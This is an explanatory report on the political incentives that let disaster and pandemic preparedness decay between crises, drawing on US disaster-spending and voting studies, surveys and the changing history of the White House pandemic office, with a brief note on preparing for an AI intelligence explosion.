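# Political incentives that erode preparedness between crises

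## Why governments let preparation lapse: the incentives and the terms

Preparedness is the money, people, plans and equipment that a government puts in place before a crisis to prevent it or limit its harm. Examples include vaccine stockpiles, flood walls and exercises in which emergency staff rehearse their jobs. Relief is what a government spends after a disaster to help victims and rebuild. A quiet period is the time between two crises of the same kind, when preparations go untested, sometimes for decades.

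Governments often build up preparedness after a crisis and then let it run down once things are calm. Researchers explain this largely through incentives, meaning what the people who control a budget stand to gain or lose by paying for protection that isn't needed that year.

In public health, this pattern is called "panic and neglect". Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) takes the phrase from Peter Sands, executive director of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It had already appeared in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The World Bank had set up that group after the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, and the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) gave the main finding in its headline. Cost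 does not seem to be the only obstacle. According to PreventionWeb, preparedness would cost about $1 per person a year in the low- and middle-income countries that had calculated it.

The Brookings commentary also estimated how much of donors' health funding went to "global functions", work such as vaccine research and outbreak surveillance that benefits many countries at once. The share rose from 23 per cent in 2013, before the West African Ebola epidemic, to 29 per cent in 2015, then fell to 24 per cent in 2017. The dollar amount fell less sharply, from $7.3 billion in 2015 to $7.0 billion in 2017, and stayed above the 2013 level of $5.9 billion. There are only three data points, and the category is wider than pandemics, but the figures suggest that some of the funding added during a crisis can outlast it.

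### Attention and events

The best-known account of fading concern is Anthony Downs's much older *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which argued that American public attention to a domestic problem passes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", whether or not anyone solves the problem. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. A dramatic event may then alarm the public and make people euphorically confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people gradually learn how much money a fix would take and what sacrifices it would require from those who benefit from current arrangements. Downs gave the example of smog, which came from millions of drivers who did not want to stop driving. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people lose heart and others suppress the thought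 or get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage. In the final, post-problem stage, attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems followed this pattern. The likely ones hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. Disasters fit that description only in part. Downs was writing about poverty, racism and pollution, which keep doing harm after the public loses interest, whereas an earthquake ends. Some loss of interest after a disaster is therefore to be expected, and one cannot tell whether it reflects neglect without knowing what happened to the protection.

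Downs thought that the agencies and programmes founded at the height of concern "almost always persist", though perhaps on far less money than the problem requires. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves, which peaked in different decades for different policy areas. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The government more typically replaced an organisation than left it unchanged.

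This is good evidence against the idea that public boredom wipes out what a crisis created. It is weaker evidence about readiness. Peters and Hogwood counted organisational changes and deliberately left out budgets, because budgets change for many reasons unrelated to political interest. But an office can keep its name and place on the organisation chart while losing the staff and supplies that made it useful.

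Political scientists who study disasters start from the event rather than the public mood. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, and Thomas Birkland later defined it precisely enough to measure. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must fall on an identifiable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. The event is only "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some of them change policy.

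Many disasters do not lead to lasting policy change. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had changed state policy as much as the other disasters he showed, such as the 1994 Northridge earthquake. But some events do have lasting effects. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the September 11 attacks, which changed aviation security around the world. This differs from Downs's view that concern mostly fades.

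According to the same paper, the opening for new policy after a disaster lasts about as long as the public and the media are watching the disaster and the recovery. A single event tends not to create such an opening, and accumulated experience of similar events does more. School shootings repeatedly dominate the agenda but seldom lead to new policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. Even a new law may show little learning, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

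### Five causes of decay

An official who knows that the risk persists may still cut the budget, so fading attention is not a full explanation. Five causes help explain such cuts. They often act together, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

The benefits of preparedness tend to arrive after the official who funded it has left office. Suppose that a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of striking in any year, independently of other years. The chance that a four-year term passes without one is 0.98^4, or about 92.2 per cent, which leaves a 7.8 per cent chance of at least one. Suppose also that a stockpile costs $10 million, keeps for twenty years and would save $100 million in the first crisis to need it. The chance of a crisis over those twenty years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent, so the expected saving is about $33 million, or roughly $25 million if future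 savings are discounted at 3 per cent a year. Within the four-year term the expected saving is only $7.8 million, less than the price of the stockpile. An official who counts that term alone ignores about three quarters of the benefit and turns down a purchase that would serve the public well. Cuts are attractive for the same reason, since an official who lets an existing stockpile expire has a 92 per cent chance of finishing the term before a crisis requires it.

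The 2 per cent is an illustration, but real estimates are of the same order. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (2005) counted three influenza pandemics in a century and so assumed one every 33 years. That is about 3 per cent a year, or nearly 12 per cent over a four-year term. The rate depends on how severe an outbreak has to be before it counts. *Global health 2050* (2024) lists at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the pandemic of 1918 and Covid-19, all far less deadly than Covid-19. Not every official considers only one term, since parties outlast their leaders and civil servants stay for whole careers. Scholars who have compared US disaster spending with election results also disagree about how far voters are to blame. The calculation shows the direction of the incentive, but not how many people act on it.

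When governments prevent a disaster, their success can look afterwards like proof that the danger was small. Ashley Fox, a health policy scholar writing in the first months of Covid-19, suggested that memories of outbreaks like SARS and MERS had made governments complacent in early 2020. Health authorities had contained both deadly coronaviruses with considerable effort, though SARS killed nearly 800 people. Malaria provides stronger evidence because the disease came back. The Brookings paper cites 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, most of which occurred because policymakers had withdrawn funding once malaria seemed to be under control.

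Preparedness also costs money every year, though its benefit may never come, and it competes with present needs for funds. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), Julie Gerberding of the drug company Merck said that money to rehearse response plans is typically missing between emergencies. Suzet McKinney, who ran a medical district in Illinois, described local leaders with scarce funds, competing priorities and no tangible sign of the next outbreak. Preparing for one kind of disaster can also weaken defences against another. In a 2008 article, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland and a co-author traced much of the failure after Hurricane Katrina to the years following September 11, when the government turned to "homeland security" and paid less attention to natural hazards.

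Preparedness also erodes when the people who remember the last crisis leave. Institutional memory is what an organisation still knows and can do after the people who learned it have gone. Written plans stay in the files, but the skill of carrying them out is lost unless somebody keeps training new staff, and training is among the things that go unfunded in a quiet period. Whole societies forget too. Kumanan Rasanathan, who moderated the same workshop, noted that the influenza of 1918 killed about half as many New Zealanders as the First World War did and gets little attention in the country today. His example concerns public memory, however, and does not show how much readiness an agency loses through staff turnover.

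Finally, a warning that seems false weakens the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue. The swine influenza of 2009 killed far fewer people than the World Health Organization and other agencies had warned it might, and critics accused them of overreacting, although Fox notes that later work found the toll had been underestimated. Even accurate forecasts will sometimes seem false. When a forecaster correctly gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster, nothing happens four times out of five. The public sees the same outcome whether the threat was always small, the response worked or the country was lucky. Fox bases the argument on people's habit of judging a danger by the examples that come easily to mind, and does not measure how much a given false alarm reduces trust.

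### Telling decay from sound reallocation

Cuts to preparedness can be justified. A threat can shrink, as when a vaccine arrives or an enemy disarms. A programme can also be poor from the start, and if many laws passed after disasters merely give more money to existing bodies, as DeLeo and colleagues say, some of that money should go elsewhere. At the workshop, Sands compared malaria with an Ebola outbreak then under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ebola had killed more than 500 people and drawn a great deal of effort and attention, while malaria had killed 20,000 people in the country over the same period. A health minister could give a good reason for moving money from Ebola to malaria.

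The reply is that past deaths are a poor guide to rare dangers, because most of the harm comes from a few very large events. One estimate cited by Brookings puts the expected loss from pandemics at around $500 billion a year, an average that includes many years without a pandemic. Sands proposed looking for spending that helps with both current diseases and future outbreaks, such as laboratories and disease surveillance that work on malaria every day and could switch to an outbreak when one came.

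There is also some evidence that policies last longer than accounts of neglect suggest. *How long do policy changes matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a study of referendums, describes policies as so persistent that technological change might make them obsolete before politics ends them. But a law can stay on the books without further effort, whereas stockpiles and trained teams need money every year and can decay if a legislature does nothing.

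A cut is sound reallocation if the risk a country would face without the protection has truly fallen, but it is decay if that risk remains and attention has faded with time since the last crisis or moved to a more gripping issue. Malaria cases had fallen when policymakers withdrew the money, but this didn't show that the underlying risk had fallen, because the programmes were keeping cases down. For a poor programme, it also matters whether something better replaced it, which is the distinction Peters and Hogwood draw between succession and termination.

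A cut to preparedness should be judged by what officials could have known when they made it. If the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year, a foolish cut will usually do no visible harm for decades, and a reasonable cut will occasionally be followed by a disaster.

### Why the question arises for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that their capabilities advance far faster than before. Technology in general might then advance faster too.

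Since 2023 governments and companies have set up bodies to prepare for advanced AI, and nobody knows how long they would have to wait before they are needed. If an intelligence explosion is near, it may come while concern is still high. If it is decades away, they face a long quiet period, with changes of government, departing staff and warnings that seem to have been false alarms. The test is also harder to apply here than for floods or influenza, where past events allow at least a rough estimate of the yearly chance. An intelligence explosion has no such record, so an official who wanted to cut the preparations could claim that the risk had fallen, and a critic would have no past frequency to cite in reply.

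## US disaster spending: what voters reward and what they forget

Officials would have more reason to pay for preparedness if voters rewarded them for it. American voters don't seem to, at least in presidential elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their data cover the 3,141 US counties, except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county.

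From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices, or nearly $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness. The relief figure is mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. The preparedness figure includes flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. Over the same period, disasters caused about $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops.

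The gap between relief and preparedness spending widened between the 1988 and 2004 elections. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the first election to $68.18 in the three years before the second, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The $0.53 excludes grants to fire departments after September 11, which mostly concerned terrorism. Including them raises the figure to $3.55, which fits the turn to "homeland security" that Birkland described. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that relief also grew because critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

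### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra modeled the share of a county's vote that went to the party holding the White House. Their model uses the party's share at the previous election, along with disaster damage, relief spending and preparedness spending in the county over the three years before the vote. It also includes fixed effects, which are one constant for each county and one for each election year. The county constants absorb lasting differences, such as a location on a floodplain, and the year constants absorb anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. In effect, the model compares each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for the national swing. Healy and Malhotra used logarithms of spending and damage per person because a few counties had far more of both than the rest.

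A county where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Even at the top of the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, the same rise in preparedness spending would win only about 0.12 points, far less than the reward for relief.

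Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief, about 1.8 per cent more for each extra percentage point the party had won there at the previous election. Preparedness spending did not follow this pattern, which suggests that officials acted as if relief were politically useful and preparedness were not. The targeting of relief also complicates the main result, because officials may have sent relief to places where their party was already gaining support. The equation controls for a county's previous vote but not for a shift towards the party that began after that election.

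Voters rewarded relief paid straight to individuals, but collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure" is therefore too broad, because the cure includes relief that voters ignored. Nearly all preparedness spending is collective too, with only 0.4 per cent going to individuals, so we can't tell from the elections whether voters object to paying in advance or simply respond to money they receive directly.

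Generous relief does not guarantee votes either. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered news coverage of the botched initial response rather than the money that followed.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

In the same paper, Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage. They first compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the two previous election cycles, allowing for earlier damage and relief. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage. Since damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, that reduction was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged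 $670 million, so the extra 1 per cent cost $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in one cycle.

A levee keeps protecting people after the first four-year cycle, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its value each year and that the money could have earned 4 per cent a year elsewhere. Over four years these rates compound to 26 and 17 per cent, so each cycle's saving is worth about 68 per cent of the one before (1/(1.17 × 1.26)). Adding up the savings from all future cycles, including a discount on the first, multiplies $7.37 by about 2.1 and gives roughly $15.

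The $15 figure is rough. The standard error of the 0.105 alone implies a 95 per cent range of about $3 to $27, without counting uncertainty about wear or interest rates. Even $3 would be a good return. The calculation also applies the percentage reduction to damage across the whole country, although only about a third of the county records show any preparedness spending. Governments probably pursue the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra point out, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. However, the damage figures cover only property and crops, which leaves out the value of lives saved.

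Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each election cycle with spending in the two cycles before it. The $7.37 saving therefore comes in a later term than the spending, although the paper describes it as a saving within "a single election cycle". They did not estimate how much damage a dollar prevents in the term when the government spends it, so their result is compatible with the claim that benefits come too late for the official who spends the money.

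The delay is fairly short, however. On their assumptions, just under a third of the total value arrives in the first cycle after the spending, when a re-elected president or a successor from the same party might still be in office. The value arrives this soon because their data mostly cover common disasters. In 95 per cent of their county records, at least one event caused $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before an election. Protection against something as rare as a severe pandemic could go unused for many terms.

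Healy and Malhotra doubted that timing explained the voters' indifference. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though it was clearer which administration had paid for them. But a levee finished within a term still provides most of its protection later, so this tests whether voters were confused about who built it, not whether they would reward protection they had already benefited from. Healy and Malhotra also found no reward for spending in the previous cycle, including in counties that then suffered a disaster. That test covered four elections, and in two of them, 1996 and 2004, the other party had held the White House when the government spent the money, so a voter grateful for the earlier work would have had little reason to thank the incumbent.

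### What people say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short objected that researchers had inferred that the public does not support preparedness because voters do not reward it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using "prevention" for what Healy and Malhotra call preparedness. In 2021, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with low trust in government also chose prevention. The samples were not random, though the researchers used quotas and weights to make them resemble the population.

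People can easily endorse prevention in a survey without meaning it, so Gilens and colleagues tried to find out whether their support was sincere. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30 per cent mentioned prevention and 33 per cent relief, which suggests that many people had thought of prevention without being prompted.

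They then tested whether opposing arguments would change people's minds. Every respondent rated nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order, and after each set said how far they agreed with that priority. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who had already read the case for relief. Support for relief fell similarly, from 0.61 to 0.55, among those who had already read the case for prevention. Prevention kept its lead, but this was a fairly weak test because respondents always read the favourable reasons immediately before answering. Some were probably agreeing with whatever they had last read, since the group that averaged 0.72 for prevention had just averaged 0.61 for relief.

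In the experiment closest to an election, respondents rated an imaginary governor seeking another term who had increased spending on prevention or relief, raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for it, and one who had declined to. Spending more on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and 1.5 points with relief. But respondents learned about the spending from the questionnaire, and they did not have to weigh an opponent or the governor's record on issues such as schools and crime. The experiment is good evidence that voters can reward prevention when they are told about it, but it gives little idea of how often they do so in practice.

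Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes, and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were proposals that legislatures put to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of these (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all such proposals in a similar period, but one more defeat would have put disaster measures slightly below the average. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes, sometimes just after a disaster. California's Proposition 1E, which authorised $4.1 billion for flood control, passed with 64 per cent of the vote in 2006. Healy and Malhotra note that experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but that large-scale action came only after Katrina.

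An earlier survey found less enthusiasm for prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent in the control group gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpreted this as limited support, since preparedness is much cheaper than repairing damage. Gilens and colleagues interpreted it as strong support, because it is far above the government's actual share. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received only about 6 per cent of combined spending on preparedness and relief. Both readings are reasonable, although people asked to divide money between two options may choose a roughly even split regardless of their views.

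Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether better information would change respondents' answers. Some respondents read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness only about $5 million more than the control group's average of $44 million. In another experiment, respondents rated a proposed dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Support averaged about 6.3 out of 10 when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. Patience predicted support for preparedness, but personal experience of disasters in the past ten years did not.

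### Why support may not turn into votes

The surveys and the election results can both be right. Preparedness wins votes only if people want it, learn that an official has paid for it and care enough to let it affect their choice. Healy and Malhotra could observe only whether all three happened together. Gilens and colleagues asked people what they wanted and then, in the governor experiment, told them who had provided it. A farmer who gets a cheque after a drought knows where it came from, but a voter who wants better levees may never learn which administration strengthened them.

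Gilens and colleagues suggest that news coverage is part of the reason, since reporters concentrate on the damage a disaster is doing. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test this directly. They found that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than smaller ones, but an expensive levee may get as little publicity as a cheap one.

Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s, offers some evidence that publicity helps preparedness spending win votes. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 per cent better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so they may have differed in other ways that affected the vote. The Bush administration cancelled the programme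 in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. Project Impact later got credit for limiting the damage.

Another possibility is that many people sincerely support prevention but still vote on the economy or their party, while those who have just received relief feel strongly about that relief. Researchers could test whether voters lack information or their support is too weak to change their votes by publicising real preparedness spending in some places and not others before an election. If voters lack information, officials can gain by advertising what they build, but if support is weak, preparedness will depend more on funding that does not have to win votes each year. Project Impact offers limited evidence that voters lack information. The election data end in 2004, so they do not cover later federal efforts such as the BRIC mitigation grants.

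Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Those who are mistaken might act differently if they saw the polling. Others may know what voters want and still judge, as Healy and Malhotra's results imply, that preparedness will not win or lose them an election.

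The same study also illustrates how hard it is to turn survey answers into budgets. Gilens and colleagues report that people who had read their state's spending figures thought spending on both preparedness and relief should be about six times as high. Multiplying both by six would not change the balance between them, and a legislature could not afford such increases for every popular programme. Anderson and her co-authors relied on what legislators said about themselves, so they could not show how those legislators would vote on a budget.

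In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, an article on the Gilens study, Short said that officials who expect prevention to go unrewarded, or even to be punished, "are wrong". But he said a backlash is unlikely only if the spending is not wasteful, both parties back the project, and officials explain why it is needed, which they rarely do for routine levee maintenance.

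### How quickly people forget floods

Even genuine support may fade during a quiet period. The best measure of forgetting here is how many households pay for their own flood insurance. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013, final version 2014) combined records of large regional floods across the United States with the number of flood-insurance policies in each community. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its old level. No effect remained after nine years, according to a summary by LSE (2014). The same rise and fall occurred when a community flooded a second time.

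Flood-insurance sales are a useful guide to how worried people are. The government's flood-insurance programme always offers cover and, as the American Economic Association (2016) explains, the price tends not to change much after a flood, so a change in sales mostly reflects a change in demand. However, federal rules require some households that receive disaster aid to hold flood insurance, which may explain part of the rise.

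A rise and fall in insurance sales would not by itself prove that people forget. Suppose a town has flooded ten times in a hundred years. A resident who knew the whole record would put the yearly chance of a flood at 10 per cent. If the town flooded again the next year, that estimate would rise to 11/101, or about 10.9 per cent, then return to 10 per cent after nine quiet years. That change is too small to cause a rush for insurance. A resident who considered only the past nine years, all of them dry, would go from zero to 11 per cent after the flood and back to zero nine years later. Gallagher found that the sales figures best fitted this second kind of model, in which people forget old floods or never knew about them.

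A community can lose its memory of a flood even if no one forgets it, because people who never experienced it move in. News of a flood can also lead people who stayed dry to buy insurance. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with ones that had, insurance rose a third as much as it did in the flooded communities.

Buying insurance is a private decision, so Gallagher's results do not show how long people support public spending on levees. There is some evidence that this support also fades. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, and some people may have worried less because repairs were under way. In their national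 surveys, Gilens and colleagues found a milder decline as Covid-19 receded. Between 2021 and 2023, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for spending more on relief fell by 3.0 points, though respondents still put prevention first. Flood-insurance sales took nine years to return to normal, but this comparison covers only two, so it cannot show whether support would keep falling.

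## The White House pandemic office, 1998 to 2026

The White House pandemic office is a much smaller matter than national disaster spending, and presidents and their advisers have decided whether to keep it with little sign of interest from voters. Since 1998 they have opened it, closed it or let it empty, and reopened it after an outbreak or attack. Its name and form have changed several times, but for most of its history it was a directorate (a team that covers one subject) on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and defence.

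The office's staff warn the president about dangerous outbreaks and get government agencies to agree on who does what. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example, gaps in federal policy on screening travellers led several governors to quarantine medical workers returning from West Africa. President Obama appointed Ron Klain as "Ebola czar", and the government soon began sending all travellers from the affected countries through five airports for screening, after which local health departments monitored them for 21 days. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had led the humanitarian response to the epidemic at the US Agency for International Development, recounted this in Just Security's *Lessons Ignored*. The change needed the aviation regulator, border officials, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), state leaders and many others, and Konyndyk thought it impossible without strong White House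 coordination.

### Openings and closings since 1998

Under Bill Clinton, Kenneth Bernard, a doctor and later a retired rear admiral, started work on international health security at the White House in 1998 and later led a new health and security office at the NSC. George W. Bush's administration closed the office. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security at the White House, called Bernard back to reopen it. The incoming Obama administration closed it again and divided its work among the directorates for preparedness and resilience, international development and nonproliferation. None of them focused mainly on biodefence and health security, according to Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies*, which traced this history during the first months of Covid-19.

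Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some 60 Senate-confirmed posts with duties in biodefence or outbreak preparedness in 2015, but none whose holder worked on those duties full time. Obama created a new directorate after the Ebola epidemic. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* dates it to the autumn of 2016, months before he left office.

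| Date | President | Change | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Work begins that leads to an NSC health office | No particular outbreak reported |
| 2001 | Bush | Office closed | New president |
| After the 2001 attacks | Bush | Office reopened | Anthrax attacks |
| 2009 | Obama | Office closed, work divided among three directorates | New president |
| 2016 | Obama | New directorate | Ebola in West Africa |
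| May 2018 | Trump | Directorate merged or dissolved | New national security adviser |
| January 2021 | Biden | Directorate restored | Covid-19 and a new president |
| 2022–2023 | Biden | Congress creates a separate office, which opens in July 2023 | Covid-19 |
| Mid-2025 | Trump | Separate office and NSC directorate both empty | New president |
| July 2026 | Trump | One official appointed to each | Ebola, hantavirus and other outbreaks |

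Every opening but the first followed a frightening event, as research on focusing events would suggest. The closings fit the timing of presidential terms better than the slow loss of interest that Downs's issue-attention cycle describes. The office that Bush reopened lasted for the rest of his presidency, more than seven years, and closed when Obama arrived. Obama's directorate lasted about a year and a half, because he created it so late in his presidency. Until 2026, when Trump partly restaffed the office his administration had emptied, every president who opened or reopened an office kept it to the end of his term.

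Every closing also followed a change of party. No president in these years handed over to a successor from the same party, so we can't tell whether such a successor would have kept the office. A new president reorganises much of the White House anyway, so some of these closings may have had little to do with pandemics.

### The 2018 reorganisation

The 2018 closure is the most disputed. John Bolton became Trump's national security adviser that April. On 9 May, the day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak, the administration dismissed Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, the senior director for global health security and biothreats, and abolished his post. Klain later wrote that this happened on Bolton's first day, but CSIS, in a commentary written soon afterwards, said it happened about a month after Bolton started.

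Ziemer's staff remained at the White House, but Bolton moved them to other parts of the NSC, including a new directorate for counterproliferation and biodefence. The administration also gave the health department more responsibility. Under the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018, the health secretary, Alex Azar, chaired a steering committee of cabinet members and delegated daily coordination to an assistant secretary, Robert Kadlec. Kadlec knew the subject well, having succeeded Bernard in the Bush White House.

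Beth Cameron, who had designed the 2016 directorate and was its first head, argued in early 2020 that closing it had lost the government valuable time. When the new coronavirus appeared, she wrote in the *Washington Post*, "there was no clear White House-led structure to oversee our response". Konyndyk wrote in Just Security that the remaining specialists were very capable but were scattered among teams with other priorities and had little access to senior leaders. He also thought the administration found it easier to propose cuts to outbreak programmes overseas because nobody senior on the NSC staff would defend them.

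Tim Morrison, in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, replied that the work had continued. He had led the merged directorate for a year before handing it to another official. It combined three existing teams, covering arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefence. Morrison argued that the subjects overlapped and that combining the experts made them stronger. He also said the National Security Council had grown too large. Its staff had quadrupled between the Clinton administration and Obama's second term, to nearly 400 people, and members of the Obama administration had called for a smaller council. Later cuts to the council left the biodefence staff untouched, he wrote.

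The merged directorate completed some of the work that critics had feared would not get done. In May 2018 CSIS warned that the revised biodefence strategy, then nine months late, might never appear. Morrison's staff helped to write it, and the administration published it that year. His staff also drafted an order on modernising influenza vaccines and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. Bolton cited that response as evidence that his team had been effective. Konyndyk answered that the outbreak had posed no real threat inside the United States and that many global health experts had criticised the American response.

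Both sides had a personal interest in the argument, since Cameron had built the directorate and Morrison had run its replacement. Morrison also published his article in mid-March 2020, too early to judge how the government would cope.

Accounts of the reorganisation disagree less about the facts than the word "dissolved" suggests. The staff kept working, but no senior director was responsible for health security alone. A pandemic specialist now had to go through a superior who also dealt with weapons and arms control, or through people in directorates with other concerns. In Peters and Hogwood's terms for federal organisations, this was closer to succession than to termination. Morrison did not claim that the danger had fallen, so the reorganisation was sound only if the replacement could do the same job.

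### What the closure did to the Covid-19 response

The best evidence that the missing directorate mattered comes from Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the health department ran over several months in 2019 with a dozen states. It simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Many of the following year's problems appeared in the exercise, including fights between states over scarce medical equipment, different policies on social distancing and federal agencies that didn't know who was in charge. Roll Call, citing the *New York Times*, reported that these lessons seemed not to have reached the top of the administration or made an impression there.

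Part of the government had foreseen what would go wrong, and a well-placed senior director might have got the president to listen. Bernard doubted that the health secretary could do this from outside the White House. He said the secretary of defence probably wouldn't return the health secretary's phone call most of the time. If he was right, moving coordination to the health department did as much harm as merging the NSC teams, and critics who blame only the merger overlook the effect of that move.

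A senior director might not have changed Trump's response, because he could have ignored them just as he ignored other officials with long experience of outbreaks. Roll Call was inconsistent on this. It reported that the lack of a top-level official concerned only with biodefence "almost certainly" affected Trump's early dismissal of the threat, but also that it was unclear whether a dedicated directorate would have got the exercise's lessons across. The more cautious statement has better support, since nobody can observe how Trump would have treated an adviser he didn't have.

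A shortage of tests was another major failure. Natasha Bajema, a former biodefence official at the Defense Department, thought enough tests at the start might have spared the country such extreme isolation measures. Staff in a White House directorate could have pressed the agencies to supply tests sooner, though they could not have manufactured them.

In 2014, Obama had no dedicated directorate either, and CSIS described his administration as slow to see that the international Ebola response was failing. He appointed Klain only in the third week of October, after the virus had reached Texas and infected two nurses there. Coordination improved quickly after that. This suggests that a president can fill the gap during a crisis by putting one person in charge, and that the main harm of having no office is the time lost before then. Cameron made a similar claim for her directorate, telling Roll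 Call that the earlier structure had produced "great policy" and that the new one was meant to save time.

Delays matter more with a disease like Covid-19, which spreads much more easily than Ebola. Closing the office probably delayed the response and weakened the warnings that reached the president, but there is no sound way to estimate the effect on deaths.

Critics objected to the decision before Covid-19. In 2018 Senator Sherrod Brown wrote to Trump that it could cost American lives, and Lisa Monaco and Vin Gupta called it dangerous. Bolton therefore had these warnings at the time, as well as the record of 2014. But one badly handled pandemic cannot by itself confirm the critics' prediction of greater risk, especially since the Obama administration had also handled the start of an epidemic badly without such an office.

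### An office created by law

Biden restored the NSC directorate in January 2021, but a president could still close it by rearranging his own staff. Congress tried to make the arrangement last through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, which both parties supported. The act created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House, alongside the NSC's team. According to *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023), a STAT News report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the law provided for a director appointed by the president and up to 25 staff.

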